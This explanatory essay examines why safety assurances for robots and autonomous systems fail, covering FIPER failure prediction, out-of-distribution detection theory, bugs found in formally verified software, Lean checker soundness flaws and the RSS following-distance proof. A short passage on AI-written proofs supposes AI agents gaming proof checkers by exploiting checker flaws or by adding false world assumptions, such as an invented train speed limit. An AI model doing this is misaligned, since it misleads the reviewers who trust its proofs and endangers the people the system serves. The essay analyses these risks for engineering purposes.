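FIPER's first signal detects unfamiliar observations with random network distillation. One network has fixed random weights, and a second is trained on observations from successful runs to reproduce the first one's outputs. The second network does this well for observations like those in its training data and usually badly for others, so the gap between the two outputs serves as a measure of novelty. Both networks receive the policy's features instead of the raw image. This helps FIPER ignore changes that do not matter to the policy, but also prevents it from detecting differences that those features leave out.

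The second signal measures how uncertain the policy is about what to do. Römer and colleagues could not simply use the variance of the movements, because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side will produce very different movements even when both are fine. FIPER instead draws between 30 and 256 candidate sequences, divides the space around the robot into cells, and computes the entropy of the positions at each step:

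$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of candidates that fall in cell $c$. If half the candidates go left into one cell and half go right into another, the entropy is 1 bit. If they spread evenly over 16 cells, it is 4 bits.

FIPER adds up each signal over a window of recent steps, so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm. It predicts a failure only when both totals exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues chose this rule because robots often handle unfamiliar scenes successfully, and because a policy can be briefly uncertain during a run that succeeds. FIPER therefore raises no alarm if the robot is confident and wrong, as the network was about the mattress.

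### Setting the thresholds

To decide how high a score has to be before it counts as a warning, Römer and colleagues use conformal calibration. In its simplest form, they record the highest score in each of $M$ successful runs, sort these values, and take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold:

$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

$\delta$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 50 runs and $\delta$ = 10%, $k$ is 46. The highest score from a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5/51, or 9.8%. The calculation requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

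The guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed failures, so a random-number generator calibrated in the same way would also satisfy it. It also holds only while conditions stay the same as during calibration. If the delivery robot did all its calibration runs on dry paving, the guarantee does not apply on wet leaves.

The number of runs also matters. Römer and colleagues had 50 for each simulated task but only ten for each physical one. With ten runs and $\delta$ = 10%, the threshold is the highest score. The chance of exceeding it is at most 1/11, or 9.1%. The formula cannot set a threshold for any lower rate, because it would need an eleventh score. They also used the same runs to train the novelty detector and set its threshold. They acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate runs, but report that sharing them worked well.

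They compared three kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Guarantee on false alarms | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value for the whole run | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| A band that follows the average score | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| A separate value for each step | No | 91% | 35% |

FIPER's main results use the last of these, which has no guaranteed limit on false alarms because each step adds another chance of one. Even the first two flagged more than 10% of successful runs. This does not contradict the theorem, since many of the test runs were under altered conditions.

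### Tasks and results

Three of the tasks were simulated: pushing blocks into boxes of matching colours, placing a block on a target area, and pushing a T-shaped object into position. The other two used real robots, one folding a rope into a pretzel and the other pushing a chair under a table. To provoke failures, the researchers used blocks of different sizes, moved the targets, changed the T's shape, and varied the starting positions of the rope and chair.

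Four existing methods served as baselines. The table gives averages over the five tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Alarm time is the share of the maximum run length that had passed when a correct alarm came.

| Method | What it measures | Balanced accuracy | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-kmeans | Distance from clusters of familiar observations | 61% | 9% |
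| RND-A | Novelty of the generated actions | 62% | 34% |
| STAC | Inconsistency between successive plans | 68% | 42% |
| logpZO | How improbable the observation is | 69% | 35% |
| FIPER, novelty signal only | | 67% | 18% |
| FIPER, action signal only | | 74% | 25% |
| FIPER, both signals | | 78% | 30% |

PCA-kmeans raised alarms very quickly but was nearly useless, because it flagged about three-quarters of the successful runs. Römer and colleagues also score speed and accuracy together by giving a correct alarm less credit the later it comes. FIPER scored 0.65 on this measure, and the best baseline scored 0.60. A method that never sounds an alarm would score 0.5, as would one that sounds it at the start of every run, so both methods leave a lot of room for improvement.

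FIPER's lead also varied by task, which the averages don't show. On each of the three simulated tasks, at least one baseline matched or slightly exceeded FIPER's accuracy, though never the same one. Its largest lead was on the pretzel task, with 85% against 67% for the best baseline, but that comparison used 20 test runs, ten of which failed. For every method, the researchers chose the window length and threshold type that gave the best results across the tasks. This was fair to the baselines, but a team with no failure data could not choose them that way.

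In two of the ten pretzel failures, the researchers had twisted the rope around its own axis, which changed how it bent. The first camera image looked normal, but once the robot laid the rope on the table, the rope sprang back towards its old shape. The policy's assumptions about the rope's dynamics were wrong. No detector could have found this from the first image, because such an error can be detected only after the world responds in an unexpected way.

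Detecting when a confident robot is making no progress requires another kind of monitor. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines STAC, which looks for erratic behaviour, with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is advancing. Römer and colleagues object that such models are slow and react only once an error has become visible. The delay is a problem when a robot is about to drop something, but it matters much less when the robot is stuck.

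### What the theory rules out

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) bears on whether a future detector could avoid all these failures. It studies detectors that learn from familiar data alone. Detection is called learnable if, as the training data grow, the detector's error approaches the lowest that its type of model can achieve. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a stated family.

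They proved that no algorithm can do this if the family includes every possible combination. The difficulty comes from overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an image is equally common in both groups. The detector should accept it if 1% of the inputs the robot meets in service are unfamiliar, but reject it if 99% are. The training data are identical in both cases, so the detector cannot learn from them which to do.

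Even without the overlap, ordinary fully connected networks can learn detection only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital cameras meet this condition, but even one with 100 black-or-white pixels can produce about $10^{30}$ different images, so the result is little reassurance in practice.

Detection is learnable under mild conditions, however, if unfamiliar inputs always stay some minimum distance from familiar ones, and a simple comparison with the nearest training examples is then enough. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should design detectors for particular settings and not expect a universal one. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several impossible cases become possible under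 a weaker definition of learning. Roughly speaking, the amount of data needed may then depend on the case instead of being fixed in advance for all cases, and a robot's engineers may not know which case they are in.

### Are the detectors measuring the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues make a different criticism. They argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is not inherently hard, since anyone can tell a dog from a truck. Confidence measures which known label fits best, and distance measures whether the features are unusual, but neither measures the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution.

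They extend the criticism to models that learn how probable each input is. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data rates inputs as less probable the further they are from 0 in either direction, and it rates a random unfamiliar input as less probable than a random familiar one 86% of the time. A badly wrong model that rates larger numbers as less probable does so 92% of the time. It does better only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to be larger on average, which no one could have learned from the familiar data.

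Adding a class for "anything else" helps a network reject new things that resemble that class's training examples, but it is less reliable for others. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice.

This criticism is convincing for detectors meant to catch anything new, but less so for FIPER, which is meant to predict failure rather than novelty. A robot does not need to detect that a block is larger than any in its training data if it can push the block anyway. But FIPER still derives its novelty signal from the policy's features, so the cat-and-dog problem fully applies to it.

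### Representing ignorance explicitly

Another response is to change what the network outputs. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single probability cannot express ignorance. The chance of drawing the ace of spades from a standard pack of cards is 1 in 52. Someone drawing from an unknown pack, which might contain duplicates, jokers or no aces, may also settle on 1 in 52 because they have no better estimate. The probability alone doesn't show whether the person knows what is in the pack.

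Manchingal and colleagues propose outputs that distinguish the two cases. One is a credal set, a range of probability distributions that narrows as evidence arrives. For the unknown pack, the range might initially be 0 to 1. Another is a random set, which can assign belief to a group of labels without dividing it among them.

The Tempe crash shows why this could matter, because a person pushing a bicycle falls between two of Uber's four classes. Suppose a network assigns 0.1 to "pedestrian", 0.1 to "bicyclist", 0.6 to "pedestrian or bicyclist", and the remaining 0.2 to all four classes together. The probability of a pedestrian is then between 0.1 and 0.9, but the probability of a pedestrian or bicyclist is at least 0.8. A planner could slow down without first deciding whether the person is a pedestrian or a bicyclist, whereas Uber's software kept changing the object's class and discarding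 its history.

The evidence comes from image classification. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, four models of the proposed type separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than four Bayesian and ensemble models, and also had confidence that matched their accuracy more closely. The random-set network took 1.9 milliseconds per image, the same as an ordinary network.

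Several of the researchers developed the models they recommend, so independent tests would be valuable. Some timings in the comparison are also odd. It lists 13 seconds per image for an ensemble, nearly 7,000 times as long as for a single network, though running a handful of networks should take far less time. The closest application to an autonomous vehicle is in *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025), which uses a random-set network to classify the weather for autonomous racing. This is still a classification task and does not show that a robot would act more safely.

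A Bayesian could reply that the card argument is unfair. Someone who keeps a full distribution over possible packs does distinguish the two cases, just as a fair coin and one of unknown bias had different variances in the earlier formula. The distinction disappears only when they reduce that distribution to a single probability for the next card. Manchingal and colleagues concede that models with several layers of probability can represent ignorance, but consider them too computationally demanding for large problems.

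They also list problems with their own approach. Calculations with sets can require a lot of computation, researchers have no agreed way to score such predictions, and most of the methods offer no statistical guarantee unless engineers add conformal calibration. Random sets also don't recover lost information, so if a dog and a cat produce the same features, they produce the same set.

The proposal is most promising when a system has detected conflicting evidence and would otherwise report a single number that hides the conflict. It helps much less when a gap in the system's knowledge leaves no trace in the features.

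### What a robot can do with a warning

A warning is useful only if the robot has something safer to do. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, lists the choices for a system that reviews each proposed action: allow it, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback, or refer it to a person. (Or runs a company in this field.) His example is a warehouse robot travelling at speed $v$, which needs this much room to stop:

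$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} + m$$

A robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, with a reaction time $\tau$ of 0.25 seconds, braking $a$ of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin $m$ of 0.2 metres, needs 0.95 metres of clear floor to stop safely. If something blocks its view and it can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it should not continue at that speed, even if its planner reports high confidence.

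The robot may not have to stop. Slowing to 1 metre per second would be enough, because at that speed it needs only 0.76 metres to stop. But this calculation assumes the floor is dry. If the floor is wet and the brakes are only half as effective, the robot needs almost 1.1 metres even at the lower speed. A fallback therefore needs its own check on such assumptions, which the run-time monitors that accompany some safety proofs provide.

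Stopping is a good default for a slow robot in a warehouse, but it would not help a drone in the air, and Schiaparelli could not stop during its descent to Mars. Asking a person works if that person is attentive and has enough time, and neither was true in Tempe. FIPER raised its alarm on average 30% of the way through a run, but this figure does not show how much time remained before the mistake became irreversible.

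Frequent false alarms add delay or work, however the robot responds to them. Suppose a robot fails on one run in a hundred, and its warning system catches 91% of failures but also flags 35% of successful runs, as FIPER did with its most sensitive threshold. Only about one alarm in forty would then be real. The robot's owner may accept this if each alarm only slows the robot for a few seconds, but a person called over for every alarm will probably soon stop hurrying. Uber's one-second braking delay came from the same trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms.

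## Formally verified software that still had bugs

A robot that monitors for unfamiliar inputs will miss some of them. Formal verification uses mathematical proofs that cover every input, and its record on verified code is very good. But every proof rests on assumptions, and researchers who looked for bugs in verified software found them where those assumptions were wrong.

### Assumptions, specification and requirement

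In the 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who both worked on methods for writing software requirements, described what such a proof establishes. Their scheme has three parts:

- the requirement $R$, which is what the customer wants to be true of the world
- the specification $S$, which describes how the machine responds to the signals it can receive
- the assumptions $W$, which are statements about the world that hold whatever the machine does

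A successful proof shows that

$$W, S \vdash R$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows logically from $W$ and $S$, with no further knowledge of the world. Looking back on the 1997 paper *Four dark corners of requirements engineering*, Zave stresses that requirements are entirely about the environment.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) gives the example of a lift whose control software can switch the motor on and off but gets the lift's position only from a sensor at each floor. The sensor turns on when the rising lift is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the lift rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the software switches off the motor as soon as the sensor turns on, the lift stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

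Suppose the requirement $R$ is to stop within half an inch of the floor. The two facts about the lift are $W$, the rule for the motor is $S$, and $R$ follows from $W$ and $S$. Now the brake wears, so the lift rises 10 inches instead of 8 and stops 1.75 inches above the floor, where passengers may trip. The software still meets its specification and the proof is still valid, but $W$ is now false, so the proof no longer guarantees anything about where the lift stops.

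*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) applies the scheme to an aircraft that overran a wet runway. The software was supposed to allow reverse thrust only while the aircraft was moving along the runway, which it detected by checking whether the wheels were turning. The wheels slid on the wet surface without turning, so the software blocked reverse thrust when the pilot tried to use it.

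Leaving a fact out of $W$ causes harm only when it makes one of the assumptions false. If the assumptions are all true and $R$ follows from them, then $R$ is true regardless of what $W$ leaves out. For example, "The wheels turn whenever the aircraft moves along the runway" is false because it leaves out wet runways. $R$ can also leave something out, like the rug in the box-pushing example, and then the system can satisfy $R$ but still get the rug dirty.

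### Smith's argument about models

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that computer scientists should stop calling formally verified programs "correct". His main example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not considered. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York.

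According to Smith, programmers form a model that leaves out most of the world, then write both the program and the specification in terms of that model. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree, which Smith calls "relative consistency", but it doesn't check the model against the world. He argues that even if someone had proved the Thule software correct, there is no reason to think the proof would have revealed the problem with the moon.

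A specification can also fail to express what its writer wants. Smith imagines a program that has to split a number $C$ into $A$ and $B$ so that $A \times B = C$. The programmer proves the program correct, enters 14 and gets 1 and 14. He adds to the specification that neither answer may be 1, and a new version, also provably correct, returns −1 and −14.

Smith wrote that verification had reached programs of a few hundred lines and doubted that it would scale, but researchers have since verified systems with tens of thousands of lines. His main argument doesn't depend on program size, though. He would largely agree with the objection that engineers can check a model against the world by measuring things, since he thought of proof as added insurance on top of experience in real use.

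He also saw that attempting a proof requires stating the model explicitly, which often exposes mistakes. For example, if an engineer writes "the lift rises another 8 inches" into a proof, the maintenance crew can check that number by measuring. Critics of verification tend to overlook this benefit.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) investigated how much these limits matter in practice. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data, and the copies have to stay consistent even if a server crashes or the network loses messages. The rules that keep the copies consistent, called protocols, are hard to program because crashes and messages can occur in a huge number of orders.

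The researchers chose three research prototypes whose developers had written machine-checked proofs. They read the code and documentation, listed the assumptions they found, and tried to break them. One of their tools made the network and disk misbehave in ways that the operating system permits, for example by duplicating messages or returning errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also tried bugs known from unverified systems. They spent more than eight months on the search and found 16 bugs:

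| System | Lines of code | Protocol bugs | Interface bugs | Specification bugs | Tool bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The interface layer is the unverified code that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. Nine of its 11 bugs made servers crash or hang, and some lost or corrupted data. Five of the 11 came from mistaken assumptions about communication, three from mistakes about how disks behave in a crash, and three from limits on memory or message size.

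One of Chapar's bugs arose because $W$ was false, even though the proof was valid. Chapar's servers sent each other updates over UDP, a basic internet protocol that can deliver the same message twice, but the proof assumed that the network never delivers duplicates. Suppose one user stores "NA" under a key and then replaces it with "Request". Another user reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a different key. The network then delivers the "NA" update to a third server a second time.

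That server checks only whether it has applied everything the update depends on. An update it has already applied passes this check, so the server applies it again and overwrites "Request" with "NA". A user of that server can then read the reply but not the request that prompted it. Chapar's proof was supposed to rule out this kind of inconsistency.

Another bug made IronFleet's tools accept any program as verified. The package combined a 64-bit prover, the component that does the logical reasoning, with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed on startup. The verifier then printed an error count of zero, because the prover had checked nothing, followed by a message reporting the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the error count, treated the program as verified and compiled it. The user saw no warning, and the build took about as long as usual. The researchers found this only because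 the mismatched libraries coincided with the build tool's failure to read the crash message.

IronFleet's specification bug was a gap in $R$. If a reply is lost, the client resends its request, and a server that does not recognise the duplicate may add 1 to a counter twice. IronFleet's code did recognise duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency did not cover duplicates. That is a fair defence of the proof, but a programmer who relied on the usual meaning of consistency could still have built a faulty application on IronFleet.

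The hardest bug to classify occurred in Verdi, when a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The leading server ran a function that called itself once for each missing entry, ran out of memory for these calls, and crashed. Verdi's tools had generated this function from verified code. Fonseca and colleagues classify this as an interface bug because the function's logic was correct and only the memory ran out. The proof had no variable for memory, so this is an ontological gap within verified software.

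The faulty interface code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, so the researchers built a test kit that concentrates on them. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but would probably do less well on a new system, because the researchers designed it after finding these bugs.

The kit also tests specifications by disabling pieces of the program at random and checking whether verification still succeeds. On three IronFleet functions, it needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that removed the handling of duplicates but still passed verification. This technique finds features that the programmers built but left out of the specification, but it cannot find features missing from both, such as the handling of jaywalkers in Uber's self-driving system.

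### What the proofs prevented

The zeros in the protocol column are as important as the 16 bugs. The study searched specifically for protocol errors and found none, even though programmers find the protocol the hardest part of a distributed system.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems, LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of 555 confirmed bugs, 12 were protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were mostly much larger, had many more features and users, and came from bigger teams. The comparison is more informative about where bugs occur, since mature, widely used systems still had protocol bugs, while no one found any in the three verified prototypes in eight months.

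They attribute this to redundancy. An ordinary bug requires one mistake, but a bug in verified code requires a mistake in the program and a matching one in the specification or the tools that hides it. As with duplicated components, this helps only to the extent that the two mistakes are independent. If the same person writes the program and the specification and misunderstands the problem, both will be wrong in the same way. Redundancy therefore protects against programming slips much better than against false beliefs about the world.

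The verified compiler CompCert shows the same pattern. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, 11 of them in CompCert. According to lecture notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, none of those 11 was in CompCert's verified core.

A 2026 experiment tested a program that AI agents had both written and proved. Ten agents had built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs that a computer can check. One of its theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. (Taken alone, this is a weak requirement, because a program that never compresses anything also satisfies it. The proofs cover the compression format as well.)

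kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blogger removed the proofs and set an AI agent to attack the code. In 105 million runs with malformed inputs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. By contrast, 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* on the ordinary zlib lists a high-severity memory overflow and several lesser flaws, although the two investigations used different methods.

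The agent did find two bugs outside the verified code. One was in the unverified part that opens archives. Given a 156-byte file whose contents had a recorded size of several exabytes, it tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The other was in Lean's runtime, the underlying code that every Lean program uses. When a program requested an array of $2^{64}-1$ bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own records. The sum exceeded the largest number it could store and wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes.

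In all these cases, proof removed the errors it covered, and the remaining errors were in places that engineers could identify beforehand. They can test the interface layer, the specification and the written assumptions, which is much less work than testing every order in which servers might crash.

### Streets, people and weather

A distributed system's assumptions are mostly about other software, so its developers can usually check them in documentation. They can read in the UDP standard that duplicates are possible, but no such document exists for a street. Jackson points out that engineers design a keyboard so that nobody can doubt whether someone pressed a key, whereas people may disagree about whether one car hit another. He adds that any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, which is the qualification problem again.

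An autonomous system also needs assumptions about its own perception. Leahy and colleagues consider the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". One component has to recognise the pedestrian in the sensor signals, another to decide to stop, and a third to work the brakes. Engineers may be able to verify each component, but combining the results is hard because the components represent the world in different terms.

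A proof about the decision component would have to assume that the car recognises every pedestrian. In Tempe, Uber's software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so a proof that the car brakes for every object classified as a pedestrian would have remained valid throughout the crash. If a neural network does the recognising, the specification $S$ is uncertain too. Godfrey and colleagues note that $S$ becomes informal for learned systems, because engineers can establish what the system does only by observing it.

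Assumptions about people almost always have exceptions. Godfrey and colleagues suggest replacing "drivers stop at red lights" with something like "99.99% of drivers stop". If the delivery robots make a million crossings a year at traffic lights and meet one approaching driver each time, about a hundred drivers will fail to stop. A proof can use this figure to put an upper limit on the expected number of collisions, provided the figure is right for that city. Limiting the chance of several collisions on the same day also requires knowing whether drivers fail to stop independently of one another. They may not, since ice can cause many drivers to slide through the lights on the same morning.

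The system may also change the world that its assumptions describe. Jackson says a new system's effects on traffic patterns and human habits are very hard to predict. For instance, pedestrians who learn that delivery robots always give way may start stepping out in front of them.

Engineers can sometimes do without an assumption. Godfrey and colleagues propose, not quite seriously, steel walls that rise from the road when the light turns red. The proof then no longer has to assume that drivers will stop, but it does have to assume that the walls and their power supply will work. Proofs about vehicle motion can allow for a range of braking strengths, and some methods cover many possible worlds at once, but they still assume that the real conditions fall within the range covered.

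Another option is to check $W$ with a run-time monitor. According to Leahy and colleagues, a monitor can detect that a car no longer slows as quickly as it should. Engineers must still design and verify the response, which could be to brake earlier, stop altogether or drive only in less hazardous conditions. They also lack good methods for telling whether a system has left the conditions it was designed for or its model of those conditions was wrong from the start.

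Leahy and colleagues would eventually like a system to assess how much a change in its environment has weakened its original verification, and perhaps to repeat the verification itself. The component that does this would also need verification.

### Proofs written by AI

Writing proofs used to take so much expert labour that few projects attempted it, but AI has reduced that labour. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a process that translates working cryptographic code into Lean and has two AI systems write the proofs, which Lean then checks. Lean (2026) lists industrial uses, including privacy software at Amazon and the main cryptographic library at Microsoft. AI provers can also handle very long proofs, such as Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

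A proof checker examines every step, so people can rely on an AI-written proof without trusting the AI, provided they trust the checker. In the summer of 2026, several people found ways to make the proof checker Lean accept false proofs. According to the developers' report, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, on 25 July. He produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks proofs. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted it (Openwall, 2026). Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after they received a report of the bug.

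Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a different flaw, outside the kernel. One text operation returned an empty string under Lean's logical definition, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results give a contradiction, which can be used to prove any statement, including Fermat's theorem. A careful reader could have noticed the problem, because Lean lists the axioms behind each proof, and the list for this proof included an axiom that means "trust the compiler".

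These flaws, some of which AI helped find, resemble the tool bugs in IronFleet. They matter more when an AI writes the proofs, because a system that searches for anything the checker will accept may find a flaw that no honest mathematician would. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes the Collatz case as a deliberate demonstration that reviewers could see through. It also reports a bet on whether, within a year, a false proof will survive both human and AI scrutiny.

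Better provers and checkers make the step from $W$ and $S$ to $R$ easier and more reliable. They can also improve the parts of $W$ that concern software, because assumptions about software can become theorems once somebody verifies it. The code in lean-zip that opens archives is an obvious candidate. Most of the 16 bugs were in code that developers could in principle have verified, though MIT's notes call verifying everything an "incredible amount of work". Cheap AI labour could make much of that work affordable. But engineers will still have to measure how slippery wet leaves are, because no proof can establish that.

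If proofs take little effort, engineers can also redo them whenever an assumption changes. This would have helped ispace when it moved its landing site, but only if somebody had noticed that the assumption about smooth ground no longer held.

AI agents add a new risk, because they could complete a proof by making a false assumption. Godfrey and colleagues list three remedies for a failed proof: strengthen the specification, assume more about the world, or weaken the requirement. In one of their examples, a railway gate starts closing when a train is 200 metres away and takes 10 seconds to close. An AI agent that had to prove the gate closes in time could make it start earlier, or it could assume that every train travels below 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The checker would accept either proof, and adding the assumption is less work. But if trains on that line run at 100 km/h, they will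 reach the crossing in about seven seconds, while the gate is still closing. Someone who knows the line therefore has to read the assumptions.

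## A proof of safe following distance and the facts it assumes

One well-known safety proof for driverless cars is short enough to go through its assumptions one by one. It is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). They argue that test driving alone cannot establish that a car makes safe decisions. By their estimate it would take about 30 billion miles, and developers would have to start again whenever they changed the planning software.

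RSS aims to ensure that a car never *causes* a collision. It cannot rule out every collision, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop the cars beside it from steering into it, and could avoid such positions only by staying off the road. Its five rules are based on the "duty of care", a legal principle that requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another. The first rule has the simplest mathematics.

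### The minimum gap

Suppose one car follows another in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can at a moment when the rear car is accelerating, and the rear car takes some time to react. The calculation uses these quantities:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- $\rho$, the rear car's response time
- $a$, the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time
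- $b_{\min}$, the least the rear car will brake after that
- $b_{\max}$, the most the front car will brake

During the response time, the rear car travels at most $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + \rho a$. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ travels $v^2/(2b)$ before it stops. The gap has to cover the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

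$$d = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it accelerates at up to 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 6 or more. The front car brakes at up to 8. In the worst case, the rear car travels 15.25 metres before it starts to brake and another 80.1 while braking, while the front car stops in 56.25 metres. The minimum safe gap is therefore about 39 metres.

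Suppose the rear car's brakes can slow it at only 4 metres per second squared. The car then needs 120 metres to stop instead of 80, and the minimum gap is about 79 metres. If it keeps the 39-metre gap, it will hit the stationary front car at about 64 km/h. The algebra is still right, but the value assumed for $b_{\min}$ is false, as was the stopping distance assumed for Jackson's lift after its brake had worn.

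### How the proof works

The gap shrinks whenever the front car slows down, so the rear car needs a rule for what to do when the gap becomes too short. In RSS, this rule is called the "proper response". For the first $\rho$ seconds, the rear car may accelerate at up to $a$. It must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it must not set off while the gap is unsafe.

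Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never runs into the one in front. The gap must become unsafe before the cars can touch, and at the moment it does, it is still just long enough for the rear car to react and stop. Each proper response therefore ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or with the rear car at a standstill, and the same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. The proof covers a journey of any length, provided the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ or rolls backwards, and the rear car always achieves $b_{\min}$.

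Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, produced a machine-checked version of the proof with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems in which software controls continuous motion. In their model, both cars may choose any acceleration within their limits while the gap is safe, and the rear car may choose any braking of at least $b_{\min}$ during a proper response. The proof therefore covers every controller that stays within these limits. They then derived specific controllers from this general model and translated them into Python by a method that preserves the proof.

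One condition they had to write down for the machine is that $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$, so the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's strongest braking. The 2017 proof relies on the same condition but mentions it only in passing. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) had already found, in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, that without this condition a car with excellent brakes can stop behind a lorry "on paper" after passing through it, because the formula compares only the places where the two vehicles stop.

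For example, suppose a car is following a lorry, both travelling at 30 metres per second. The car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the lorry at no more than 4. The formula gives a negative minimum distance, which implies that any gap is safe. But the car gains 0.75 metres on the lorry during its response time and another 1.1 metres before their speeds match, so they collide if they start one metre apart. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation for such cases.

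This was a gap in the mathematics, and more mathematics closed it. Most of what they found next was of a different kind.

### Friction, hills and other people's brakes

The two braking limits look like properties of the cars, but they also depend on the road. Tyres can push against the road with a force of at most $\mu$ times the force that presses the car onto it, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. On a slope the pressing force is smaller, and gravity pulls the car downhill. On a descent at angle $\theta$, the strongest possible braking is therefore

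$$b = g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta)$$

where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. With $\mu = 0.6$, a car on a level road can brake at 5.9 metres per second squared. On a hill that drops one metre in ten, it can manage only 4.9. If ice reduces $\mu$ to 0.1, the result on that hill is zero, and the car cannot stop at any following distance.

Koopman and colleagues describe many other influences on braking. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car and have less left for braking. Brakes weaken when they are hot, wet or worn. A weather service may know the average state of a kilometre of road, but braking depends on the few metres under the tyres. After snowfall, the front car may brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice.

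The front car's maximum braking is even harder to know. Few cars brake at more than 1 g, but some owners fit better brakes or tyres, and how hard a car brakes can also depend on the driver's leg strength. Some tyres have a friction coefficient above 1, so a rigorous proof cannot put a general limit on braking without restricting which tyres people may use.

Some events violate the proof's assumptions. A boulder that falls onto the road can stop the front car faster than any brakes could. A lorry can spill its cargo, such as the load of slime eels that Koopman and colleagues cite. Another car can cut in, or the front car can swerve and reveal a much slower one.

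Intel paid for this research, employed Weast, and used RSS in its test cars, so the criticism did not come from rivals. The researchers wanted to know which values to put into the formula, and they did not think the list made RSS useless.

### What cautious values cost

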